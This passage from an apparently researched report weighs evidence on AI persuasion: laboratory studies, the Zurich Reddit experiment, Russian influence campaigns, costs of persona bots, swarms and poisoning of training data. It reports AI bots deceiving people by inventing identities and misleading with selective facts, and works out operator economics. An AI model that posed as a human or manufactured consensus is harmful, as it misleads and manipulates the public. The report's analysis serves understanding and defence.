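The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with its guardrails, and had nearly the same results. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theories and fell by 12.9 when it argued against them. In the third, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.2 points when it argued against the theories, but raised belief by only 4.8 when it argued for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often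 because the accurate facts it brought up led it to argue against the theory instead.

The topics probably explain the apparent conflict between this and the finding that made-up information adds nothing. There are plenty of true points to make for higher taxes, so a model gains little by inventing more. Far fewer true points support a false theory, so a model arguing for one loses much of its case when it has to be accurate. It can still mislead people with true facts that lack context, which is called paltering, and fact-checkers would find nothing to correct.

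Corrections reduced belief. After hearing the case for a theory, people talked to a second AI that told them what had been false. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the participants knew that the researchers had deceived them. People deceived by a persona bot would usually get no correction, and its operator would be unlikely to tell it to be truthful.

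### How long the effect lasts

The effect in the 2024 conspiracy study had not shrunk after two months, but that seems to be an exception. In four other studies that measured opinions again later, much of the effect had disappeared. The studies used different models and subjects, so their figures can't be combined to show how quickly the effect fades.

| Study | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
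|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, on tuition for immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, on 707 issues | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, on presidential candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contests with people | Five to ten months | 14% for AI, 5% for human persuaders |

In the last of these, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again in September 2026. The AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers also offered people a new £1 bonus. By then, neither Claude's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much people gave to charity.

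An operator who wanted to influence an election would therefore do best to hold the conversations in the final weeks before the vote, or to keep talking to the same people. The assumption behind Barnes's companion bot and Alexander's false friends is that repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it, but nobody has yet shown whether this is true.

### Objections to the experiments

The participants were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that it is unclear how many people would keep up a long, fact-filled political discussion with an AI outside a survey. In the earlier example of 100,000 recipients, low reply rates kept the overall effect small.

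Participants also know they are in a study, and may report the change of mind they think the researchers want. The 2026 contests partly address this problem. People who talked to a human debater had as much reason to please the researchers as those who talked to an AI, so politeness can't easily explain the AI's lead. Politeness is also unlikely to explain a difference that lasted five to ten months. The donations also cost people money, though only pennies.

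Most participants knew they were talking to an AI. Those in the election experiments also knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a persona bot hides both its nature and its purpose. Under Friestad and Wright's model, hiding the purpose should make persuasion easier. In the 2026 contests, the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and the AI still won. That doesn't settle the question, since many participants may have guessed that it was an AI. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time. They also agreed with their opponent more when they thought it was an AI, though they may have thought so because its arguments were good.

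Nearly all the evidence comes from typed conversations between strangers. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that models also persuaded people in spoken conversations, but only 24 people took part in the spoken version. Friends and relatives may be much more persuasive than the strangers the AI outperformed, so the contests don't show that a bot could outweigh their influence.

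A more basic criticism is that most studies take only one measurement of persuasion, at the end of a single conversation. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, point out that people may find an argument convincing without changing their opinion, or feel influenced without acting on it. They had 770 Italians talk to a model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each time, participants rated their conviction, how much their opinion had changed, and how human the model seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Convictions stayed largely stable. People who reported more change in opinion tended to trust AI more, be more agreeable and outgoing, and enjoy thinking hard.

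The experimenters can fairly reply that this design encouraged resistance. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their own position, and in the early rounds the software offered them ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" Everyone talked to a model, so there was no comparison group to show whether their convictions would have changed anyway. People are also poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed, so other studies compare ratings from before and after. The title's claim that only susceptible people respond is hard to reconcile with the 2026 contests, in which AI outperformed human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants.

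Carrillo and colleagues' argument about action is better supported. The donation experiment shows that AI can change behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, which found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. A bot that is good at changing survey answers may therefore not be the best at getting people to vote or protest.

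Wardle and colleagues object in general to relying on short-term trials. A trial normally gives everyone in a group the same treatment, but a chatbot's replies depend on what each person writes. They also argue that researchers rarely ask what participants think the machine is, whose interests they believe it serves, or whether they check what it tells them. Researchers could therefore credit the chatbot's arguments with an effect that came from people's trust in computers.

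Experimenters can answer that even when conversations differ, random assignment lets them measure the average effect of assigning people to a particular bot, which is also what an operator would want to know. The criticism is stronger when researchers try to explain that effect. The speed limit in the 2026 contests was a rare direct test of one explanation, but even that changed the length, pace and content of the messages at once.

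A bot can also antagonise some people without this showing in the average. Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy study and found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". They raise the possibility that such conversations strengthened the beliefs they were supposed to weaken. Experimenters could check by reporting how many people's beliefs strengthened and how many weakened, as well as the average change. The transcripts may overstate the resistance that persona bots would meet, since some of these participants objected to arguing with a machine and would not have known that a persona bot was one.

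## Whether bots change beliefs outside the laboratory

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part and are usually paid for their attention. An anonymous team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part, and reported that its bots changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. Studies of earlier influence campaigns and of ordinary election campaigning have mostly found no detectable effect. Much of the gap comes from differences in the audiences and in what the researchers counted as a changed mind.

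### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The team used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users that also supplied Olejnik's test discussions. People post opinions there and award a "delta" to any commenter who makes them reconsider, as a public statement that their view has changed. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's accounts posted comments without revealing that language models had written them, according to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

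Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. It generated 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the team excluded those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

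| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their last 100 posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on comments that had earned deltas in the past | 9% | 5–14% |
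| Human commenters | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The team also ranked the bots against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised bots ranked above 99% of these users and 98% of the forum's experts, users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

Personal data added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and training a model to imitate successful comments made it less persuasive. These results fit the laboratory evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that tailoring added little and that imitation didn't help.

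According to the team, no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. But Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the accounts' owner. Bots that people can't recognise may therefore still lose most of their accounts. If Reddit had hidden the bot's comment on any of the 478 posts, the success rate among people who could read the comments was higher than the team reported.

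### How the experiment ended

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told their users on 26 April. The team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anybody.

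The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned all the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish, a university spokesperson said in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

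This leaves an eight-page summary and an archive of the bots' comments, which Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The archive doesn't show which of the three kinds of bot wrote each comment, so outsiders can't use it to check the comparison between them.

### What a delta measures

More than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis, which could make the bots seem more persuasive than they were. If the three conditions were about the same size, the reported rates imply about 70 deltas from 478 posts. Counting every dropped post as a failure would give 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives overall totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. Both rates are more than twice the human rate, which might also fall if it included deleted posts. The bots probably did have an advantage, but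 it may be smaller than the team reported.

It is less clear that the advantage comes from AI. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the team's instructions to the models, which prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the models to make up a persona and share its past experiences. One bot invented a Hispanic wife, her Salvadoran parents and two dissenting aunts to support its views on immigration. Willison points out that the experiment may show only that debaters who can invent a life story do better than debaters who can't. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed to test bots that couldn't invent anything or people who could. The distinction doesn't matter to someone running persona bots, because the bots invent life stories anyway.

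The forum is also about the most favourable place for a bot. Its users have asked strangers to argue with them, so the bots didn't have to overcome the habits that protect people from persuasion elsewhere. A message about the same subject would surely be less persuasive to someone who wanted to be left alone, though the experiment didn't measure how much less.

A delta also doesn't mean that someone has changed sides. In an example from the team's summary, a user argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. The user gave one delta to a commenter who brought up neglected drawbacks and another to someone who suggested raising every teacher's pay. Neither delta required the user to give up the original opinion. Some people may award deltas out of politeness or because they admire a good argument. The team didn't check anyone's views again weeks later,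 and it learned nothing about people who read the discussions without taking part.

mssv's *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* also relays the objection that some of the posters may have been bots. Human commenters would have been arguing with the same bots, so this would inflate the AI's lead only if bots gave deltas more readily to text by other language models than to text by people.

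### The identities the bots claimed

The bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined how common claimed identities like these were by using a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each of the 1,532 comments in the released archive.

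The bots claimed an identity of their own, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience, in 43% of the comments. They referred to an identity of the person they were addressing in 46%, and did at least one of the two in 67%. They relied on outside sources, such as laws and research, in 75% of the comments and on personal experience in 65%, but mentioned formal credentials in only 4%. They disagreed with the poster on something in almost all the comments, but also conceded a point in 73%.

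The 46% figure is probably too high. Among its examples, the paper counts one comment because it mentions "teenagers" and another because it mentions American tourists and Europeans, but neither seems to be about the person it answers. The 43% figure is more reliable because first-person claims are easier to recognise.

Jaidka and Ahmed contrast the bots with people on the same forum, most of whose comments make no claim to authority, according to earlier research. They did not compare bots and people within the same discussions or test whether comments with invented identities earned more deltas than the others. Their analysis makes Willison's explanation more plausible, because the bots used their freedom to invent so often, but can't confirm it.

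### Russian accounts on Twitter

Most real campaigns target people who haven't asked for an argument. The most closely studied is that of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. The staff were people rather than bots, but they too had to reach strangers and persuade them.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. They also collected the posts from every account these people followed. They estimate that the Russian accounts could have reached 32 million Americans.

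Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the accounts were promoting Donald Trump mostly to people who already supported him.

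Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian posts on Twitter and changes in people's opinions, polarisation or votes. Their best estimate was that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so the study can't quite rule out an effect as large as the margin in a very close state, although Hillary Clinton would have needed several more states to win the election. The researchers couldn't tell which posts people read, and they didn't study other platforms or other parts of the Russian effort, such as hacking.

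Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied people who had interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by following one or liking a post. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017 and found no substantial change on six measures, including policy opinions and feelings about the other party. The people most likely to interact with the accounts were those who mainly followed politicians and commentators from their own side.

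Only 44 people in the main analysis had their first interaction between the two surveys, so a small effect would have been easy to miss. A longer comparison used surveys from February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. It showed no effect either, but it measured only where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Bail and colleagues had no data on voting and did not include independents. Their two main surveys came a year after the election, when Twitter had already suspended many of the accounts.

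Some evidence does suggest an effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper which found that users changed how often they tweeted, and the sentiment of their tweets, after the Russian accounts contacted them. Contacting users is closer to what a persona bot does than publishing posts that appear in their feeds. But the finding is only a correlation, and a change in how someone tweets doesn't necessarily mean that their beliefs changed.

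### Campaigners at the door

Observational studies like these can miss something that random assignment would reveal. Political scientists have run many randomised experiments on ordinary campaigning, in which some voters get a visit, call, letter or advertisement and others don't. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 of these experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

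Kalla and Broockman explain in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) that some voters can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. Working America, a group that canvasses voters, ran small experiments early in a campaign to find out which kinds of people its canvassers could persuade. In one state, visiting those people gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, compared with using polls and intuition to choose whom to visit. A bot operator could in principle copy this method more cheaply, but would have difficulty finding out which conversations had worked, since strangers have no reason to fill in an operator's survey.

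Kalla and Broockman's result concerns candidates in general elections, where most voters can choose by party. It can't rule out larger effects on unfamiliar issues, where chatbots have been most persuasive in the laboratory. Canvassers also spend only a few minutes at the door, so these experiments don't measure what months of friendly conversation might do.

### Changing the subject

All these studies measured changes in opinions or votes, but an operator may instead want to change what people talk about. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who tracked Storm-1516, told Jackson and Hendrix that this is the campaign's aim. His team followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his wife. The stories contained words that people had hardly ever used in connection with him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could track each story by counting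 posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and the word. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of all posts about him.

Linvill argues that this can be as powerful as persuasion, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. The 8% presumably includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories, and posts by the influencers the Russians used to spread them. Still, the effect is much larger than any that researchers have found on opinions, and Bail and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't measure changes of this kind.

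False claims can also reach voters through chatbots' answers. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on the eve of the November 2026 US midterms, describes a video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. The video came out the day after early voting began, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. People who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, so they don't treat a false story in the reply with the suspicion they would have for a stranger's message. The article was published too early to show whether the video changed any votes.

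In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues reported in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that they had found no clear evidence of fully autonomous groups of bots running influence operations at scale, though they thought the necessary technology was advancing rapidly. DiResta, writing the same month, left open whether AI campaigns influence public opinion.

### From a million readers to a few hundred

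The earlier example of 100,000 recipients was about the change in average attitude, but a similar calculation can count supporters. Suppose that bots' replies reach 1,000,000 people and 2% of them, or 20,000, get into a conversation with a bot. If the conversations raise the share of these people who support a position by 3 percentage points, the position gains 600 supporters. If 40% of the effect persists until it matters, the gain is 240.

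These figures are invented. Doubling any of them doubles the result, but some could plausibly vary much more than others. The table changes one figure at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Figure | Low | High | Supporters remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who converse (2%) | 0.1% | 10% | 12 to 1,200 |
| Persuasion effect (3 points) | 1 point | 13 points | 80 to 1,040 |
| Persistence (40%) | 14% | 57% | 84 to 342 |

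The two persistence figures are the lowest and highest for AI in the follow-up studies described earlier. The 13-point figure is the immediate rise in support for the tuition policy in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. The other limits are guesses. Persistence matters least, because even a permanent effect would leave only 600 supporters. The share of people who converse matters most, because it has the widest range and the least evidence.

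Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with a bot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the bot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to a million people would produce about 8,800 conversations and 106 lasting supporters. Fewer people might respond to a stranger who offered no money, though more might respond to an irritating reply under their own post.

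Even the original 240 voters would rarely decide an election. If a million voters had seen the replies and all 240 had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by 0.048 percentage points, about a sixteenth of Trump's margin in Wisconsin.

The calculation would overstate the bots' gains if, like the Russian accounts, they mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Suppose a 3-point effect was measured in a group where half already held the position, so the bot won over 6% of the other half. If three-quarters of the 20,000 already agree, only 5,000 are left to persuade, and at the same 6% rate the bots gain 300 supporters at first instead of 600.

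The estimate could also be too pessimistic, because it ignores the 980,000 people who read a reply but didn't respond. If reading persuaded 0.1% of them, the operator would gain 980 supporters. If the same 40% stayed persuaded, 392 would remain, more than the conversations produced. Neither the Zurich team nor the laboratory researchers measured the effect on these silent readers, who are the largest group in the calculation.

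### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues used their advertising trials to compare the cost of persuasion by chatbot with that of ordinary political advertising. They assumed that a chatbot conversation would raise support by 5 percentage points in the long run, the effect that remained after about five weeks in their first experiment. At $2.39 per conversation, persuading one person would cost about $48.

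| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, participants from a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbots' apparent cost advantage depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in the real world, while an advertisement keeps only 1%. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. If the chatbots kept only half of their effect, they would cost $96 to $148 per voter and lose most or all of their advantage even over advertising at $100.

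There are signs that they would lose some of it. People who came from Meta's advertisements were less willing to engage with the bot than paid survey participants. The $53 figure includes people who wrote only one message, and counting only those who wrote at least two raises it to about $73. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a policy, which may not affect how they vote.

Chatbots are also limited by how many people they can reach. The survey site had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would gain 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods.

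The operator of a persona bot doesn't have to buy advertisements or pay people to talk. At the prices assumed earlier for a leading model, 20,000 conversations would cost about $2,750 and the accounts another $4,000, or about $28 for each of the 240 lasting supporters. If the bots had to write to all one million people privately instead of replying where many could read them, the unanswered messages would raise this to about $66, close to what Chen and colleagues estimated for chatbots that don't hide what they are. On these assumptions, deception saves the operator some money but doesn't make persuasion dramatically cheaper.

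### Whether the fear of exposure deters sponsors

Deceptive campaigns also risk a backlash that honest advertisers don't face. Alexander expected this to deter many sponsors, because people who found out that a company or movement had been using false friends would turn against it and its cause. The argument is strongest when the gains are small. Suppose a campaign wins 240 supporters but would lose its sponsor 10,000 if the public found out. It is then worth running only if the chance of exposure is below 2.4%.

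The Zurich experiment partly supports this. Its sponsor was a university with a reputation to protect, and exposure kept the team from publishing and brought a formal warning and legal threats. But the moderators found out because the researchers told them. Reddit's filters had caught most of the accounts as spam without revealing who ran them, so an operator who hadn't told the moderators might never have faced any backlash.

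The argument therefore works only if someone discovers the bots and also traces them to their sponsor. A sponsor can make tracing harder by hiring a contractor, as the clients of the Israeli network that Meta removed apparently did. If investigators discover one campaign in five and can name the sponsor in one in ten of those, the chance that a sponsor is named is 2%, which is low enough in the example for the campaign to go ahead.

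A campaign can even aim to provoke backlash. A sponsor could run clumsy bots that praise an opponent, wait for someone to expose them, and let the opponent take the blame. The bots would not need to persuade anybody, and being easy to detect would help. Once people know this is possible, a guilty sponsor can also claim that somebody framed them, which makes backlash even less of a deterrent.

Foreign governments may not fear exposure much, since few voters in the target country supported them anyway. Exposure can even help a government that wants its rival's citizens to distrust their own elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led some to doubt whether the election was legitimate.

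## Many personas at once and the appearance of agreement

A group of bots can influence people who never talk to any of them. Suppose someone opens a thread about a proposed bypass and finds ten people in favour. Whatever the arguments, the reader may take that much support as a sign that the bypass is a good idea, which psychologists call informational influence. The reader may also conclude that supporting the bypass is acceptable there and that opposing it could be awkward, which is called normative influence. Synthetic consensus has both effects by making bots look like ten separate people.

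### What ten matching comments are worth

Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the bypass would or wouldn't reduce traffic. Each of the ten commenters has formed a view independently and has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the bypass would reduce traffic, the chance that all ten say so is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. If it wouldn't, the chance is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 0.01%. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which is how far the comments should shift the reader's odds.

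If one operator runs all ten accounts and would have posted the same comments whether or not the bypass would work, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, and the comments give the reader no evidence either way.

| Who wrote the ten comments | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief should go from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who judged independently | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| Ten people repeating one source that is right 60% of the time | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
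| One operator who would say the same either way | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The situation in the middle row can arise without bots or dishonesty. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) makes the same point about AI services that summarise each other's reports: three publishers relying on one assertion still provide only one original source of evidence.

Bots can also outnumber people in a discussion. If seven bots say the bypass wouldn't help and three independent people say it would, a reader who gives every comment equal weight will think the odds are about 5 to 1 that it wouldn't help. Based on the three real comments alone, the odds would be about 3.4 to 1 that it would.

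### The argument about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) gives a five-step argument for how an operator might produce such agreement on a large scale. The 22 authors include Menczer, who helped expose the fox8 network, and Pennycook and Rand, who worked on the 2024 conspiracy study. The paper defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that work towards a shared goal with little human supervision.

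| Step | What the swarm does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities | Each account keeps its own character and memories, and can stay active around the clock for months | A bot kept volunteers' trust for a week in Gressel and colleagues' trial, but not for months |
| Entry into communities | The agents work out who is connected to whom, find receptive groups and copy their way of talking | By the Zurich team's account, no Reddit user suggested that its bots were AI, but spam filters hid most of their accounts |
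| Coordination | One operator runs thousands of personas that make the same point in different words | The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 accounts, though mainly to inflate numbers |
| Adaptation | Software tries many versions of a message and spreads the ones that work | Choosing replies by their predicted effect made chatbots more persuasive in the laboratory |
| Synthetic consensus | Accounts that seem unconnected agree with each other in several communities and like each other's posts | Experiments have tested parts of this step separately |

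In this account, the last step does most of the harm. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* notes that apparent agreement can influence people even when they dispute the individual claims. Agreement that seems to come from both political sides would be especially convincing. Real people may then sincerely repeat the view, which adds to the apparent agreement.

Schroeder and colleagues also worry about the "wisdom of crowds", in which a group's combined judgement tends to beat an expert's. This works only if people judge independently, so that their errors partly cancel out, but a thousand accounts run by one operator all make the same error.

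### Harms that don't require persuasion

A swarm could also harass critics into silence without changing anyone's opinion. Thousands of personas could send a journalist or politician abuse that responds to whatever the target says and looks like spontaneous public anger. The target might withdraw from public life before investigators work out that the abuse was organised.

Some text is written for machines instead of people. In "LLM grooming", an operator publishes large numbers of false stories online so that developers will collect them as training data for future language models. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of domains. Its sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they exist for the programs that collect web pages. This is evidence of what the operators intend, but it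 doesn't show how much of the material any model has absorbed.

A fake consensus might influence a language model without retraining. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked leading models the same question many times, with and without a manufactured consensus, and found that the models conformed to it. A chatbot that searches the web might therefore repeat the swarm's view to its user, although the experiment didn't test that.

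The article also lists telling each community a different story to keep them apart, discouraging particular groups from voting, and spreading doubts about courts and election officials until postponing an election seems reasonable. The authors call all of these "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. They are better read as things to watch for than as a forecast.

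### How far people follow a majority

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several others, all working for Asch, give the same obviously wrong answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, report that participants went along with the group in 37% of trials, while *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) puts the figure at about 32%. By either figure, people resisted a unanimous group most of the time. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports that later research found even one dissenter significantly reduces the pressure to conform.

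Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of the group. Someone reading a thread can disagree silently, which should weaken normative influence. But the effects of a bypass are much harder to judge than the length of a line, so informational influence could be stronger.

Votes can influence readers too. In 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported an experiment on a news site in which they randomly gave some new comments a single positive vote. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average. A fake negative vote had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it.

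*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on comments. The researchers showed 3,868 Americans three posts by a racial justice organisation, with either no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing ones under each post. The comments were real ones from Facebook. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organisation by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. They also lowered the share of people who pledged part of a possible lottery prize to the organisation by 5.3 percentage points, from 73%. Supportive comments had no significant effect, so bots that attack other people's posts may achieve more than bots that praise their operator's own.

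It is less clear that the comments worked by making a view look common. Donati and Song asked participants to guess how many others in the study agreed with a conservative statement about race. Opposing comments clearly raised these guesses only among Democrats, but they reduced donations among both Democrats and Republicans. The commenters' arguments may have persuaded some people, and there were only two comments, too few to resemble a crowd.

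The researchers also tested comments on about a million Facebook users, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Only 0.29% expanded the post, which they had to do to see the comments. In the earlier example, persuading 0.1% of 980,000 silent readers gained the operator 980 supporters. At the rate in the Facebook test, only about 2,800 of those readers would have opened the comments, and the bots would have had to persuade about a third of them to gain as many supporters. Comments matter more on Reddit, where people come mainly to read them.

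The Facebook experiment also shows a problem with using engagement to adapt a swarm's tactics: engagement can be counted instantly, but it is a poor measure of whether people changed their minds. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 43%, but most of the additional responses supported the organisation. Bots that learned from these responses might classify their attacks as having backfired, even though the survey suggests the attacks were working.

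### People facing several AIs

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had 94 people discuss topics such as self-driving cars with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same in each case, and participants knew the agents were AI. When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and some people reacted by moving further from the agents' position.

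Six of the 30 people who faced five agents reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with one of the 31 who faced a single agent. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. But the number of agents did not significantly affect how much people treated the agents' views as evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that people think of AI agents as one system repeating itself. That reasoning is sound, as the bypass example shows, but people can only apply it when they know the agents are AI. Persona bots hide this, so people might treat their agreement as stronger evidence.

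People seem to treat agreement among AIs as evidence when a question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People relied too heavily on AIs that strongly agreed with each other, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels didn't improve accuracy further.

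In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents played a game in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. When three of the 24 players were agents, the group agreed more strongly than an all-human group. When a third or half were agents, agreement fell. When three-quarters were agents, agreement recovered, but the group described the shape in the agents' terms. When at least a third of the players were agents, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards the people's.

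The agents had no instructions to persuade anyone. They were influential because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. People were generally less willing to copy partners they thought were AI, but this reluctance disappeared in the groups with the most agents, even though people there were less happy with the final description. People would not have this reluctance toward a persona bot they believed was human.

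This is close to what Schroeder and colleagues fear, but the game rewarded people for matching their partners, and nobody has strong convictions about an abstract shape. The groups with the most agents also had only six people each. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used divisive topics instead. In its preliminary results, networks of half people and half AIs ended less polarised than all-human ones. None of these experiments tested an operator's bots posing as unrelated people and all pushing the same view in a political discussion.

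### Agents persuading other agents

Researchers can simulate an entire network by replacing the people with language models. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (August 2026) reports 4,400 such simulations, which used four models, 55 policy statements and five networks of 18 to 42 agents, arranged like real groups on Twitter. One agent argued for a policy over ten rounds while the others read, posted, liked and shared. After each round, the software measured the other agents' opinions with a multiple-choice question.

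With GPT-4o and one persuader, 53% of the other agents moved noticeably towards the persuader's position and ended on its side. A second persuader arguing the opposite brought average opinion back towards the opinion the model gives without any discussion. But 58% of individual agents swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader.

Agents that passed on a persuader's message also influenced others, though usually much less than the persuader did. In the simulations with two persuaders, seeing the opposing persuader's own posts was associated with a total shift of 22–32% of the opinion scale, compared with about 2–5% for relayed posts. The relaying of messages, the "cascades" in the paper's title, was therefore a fairly small part of the effect.

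These results may be weak evidence about people. All the agents in a simulation ran on the same model, so they shared its opinions and habits. Their starting views came from their positions in the network rather than from real people, and the researchers did not check the results against human data.

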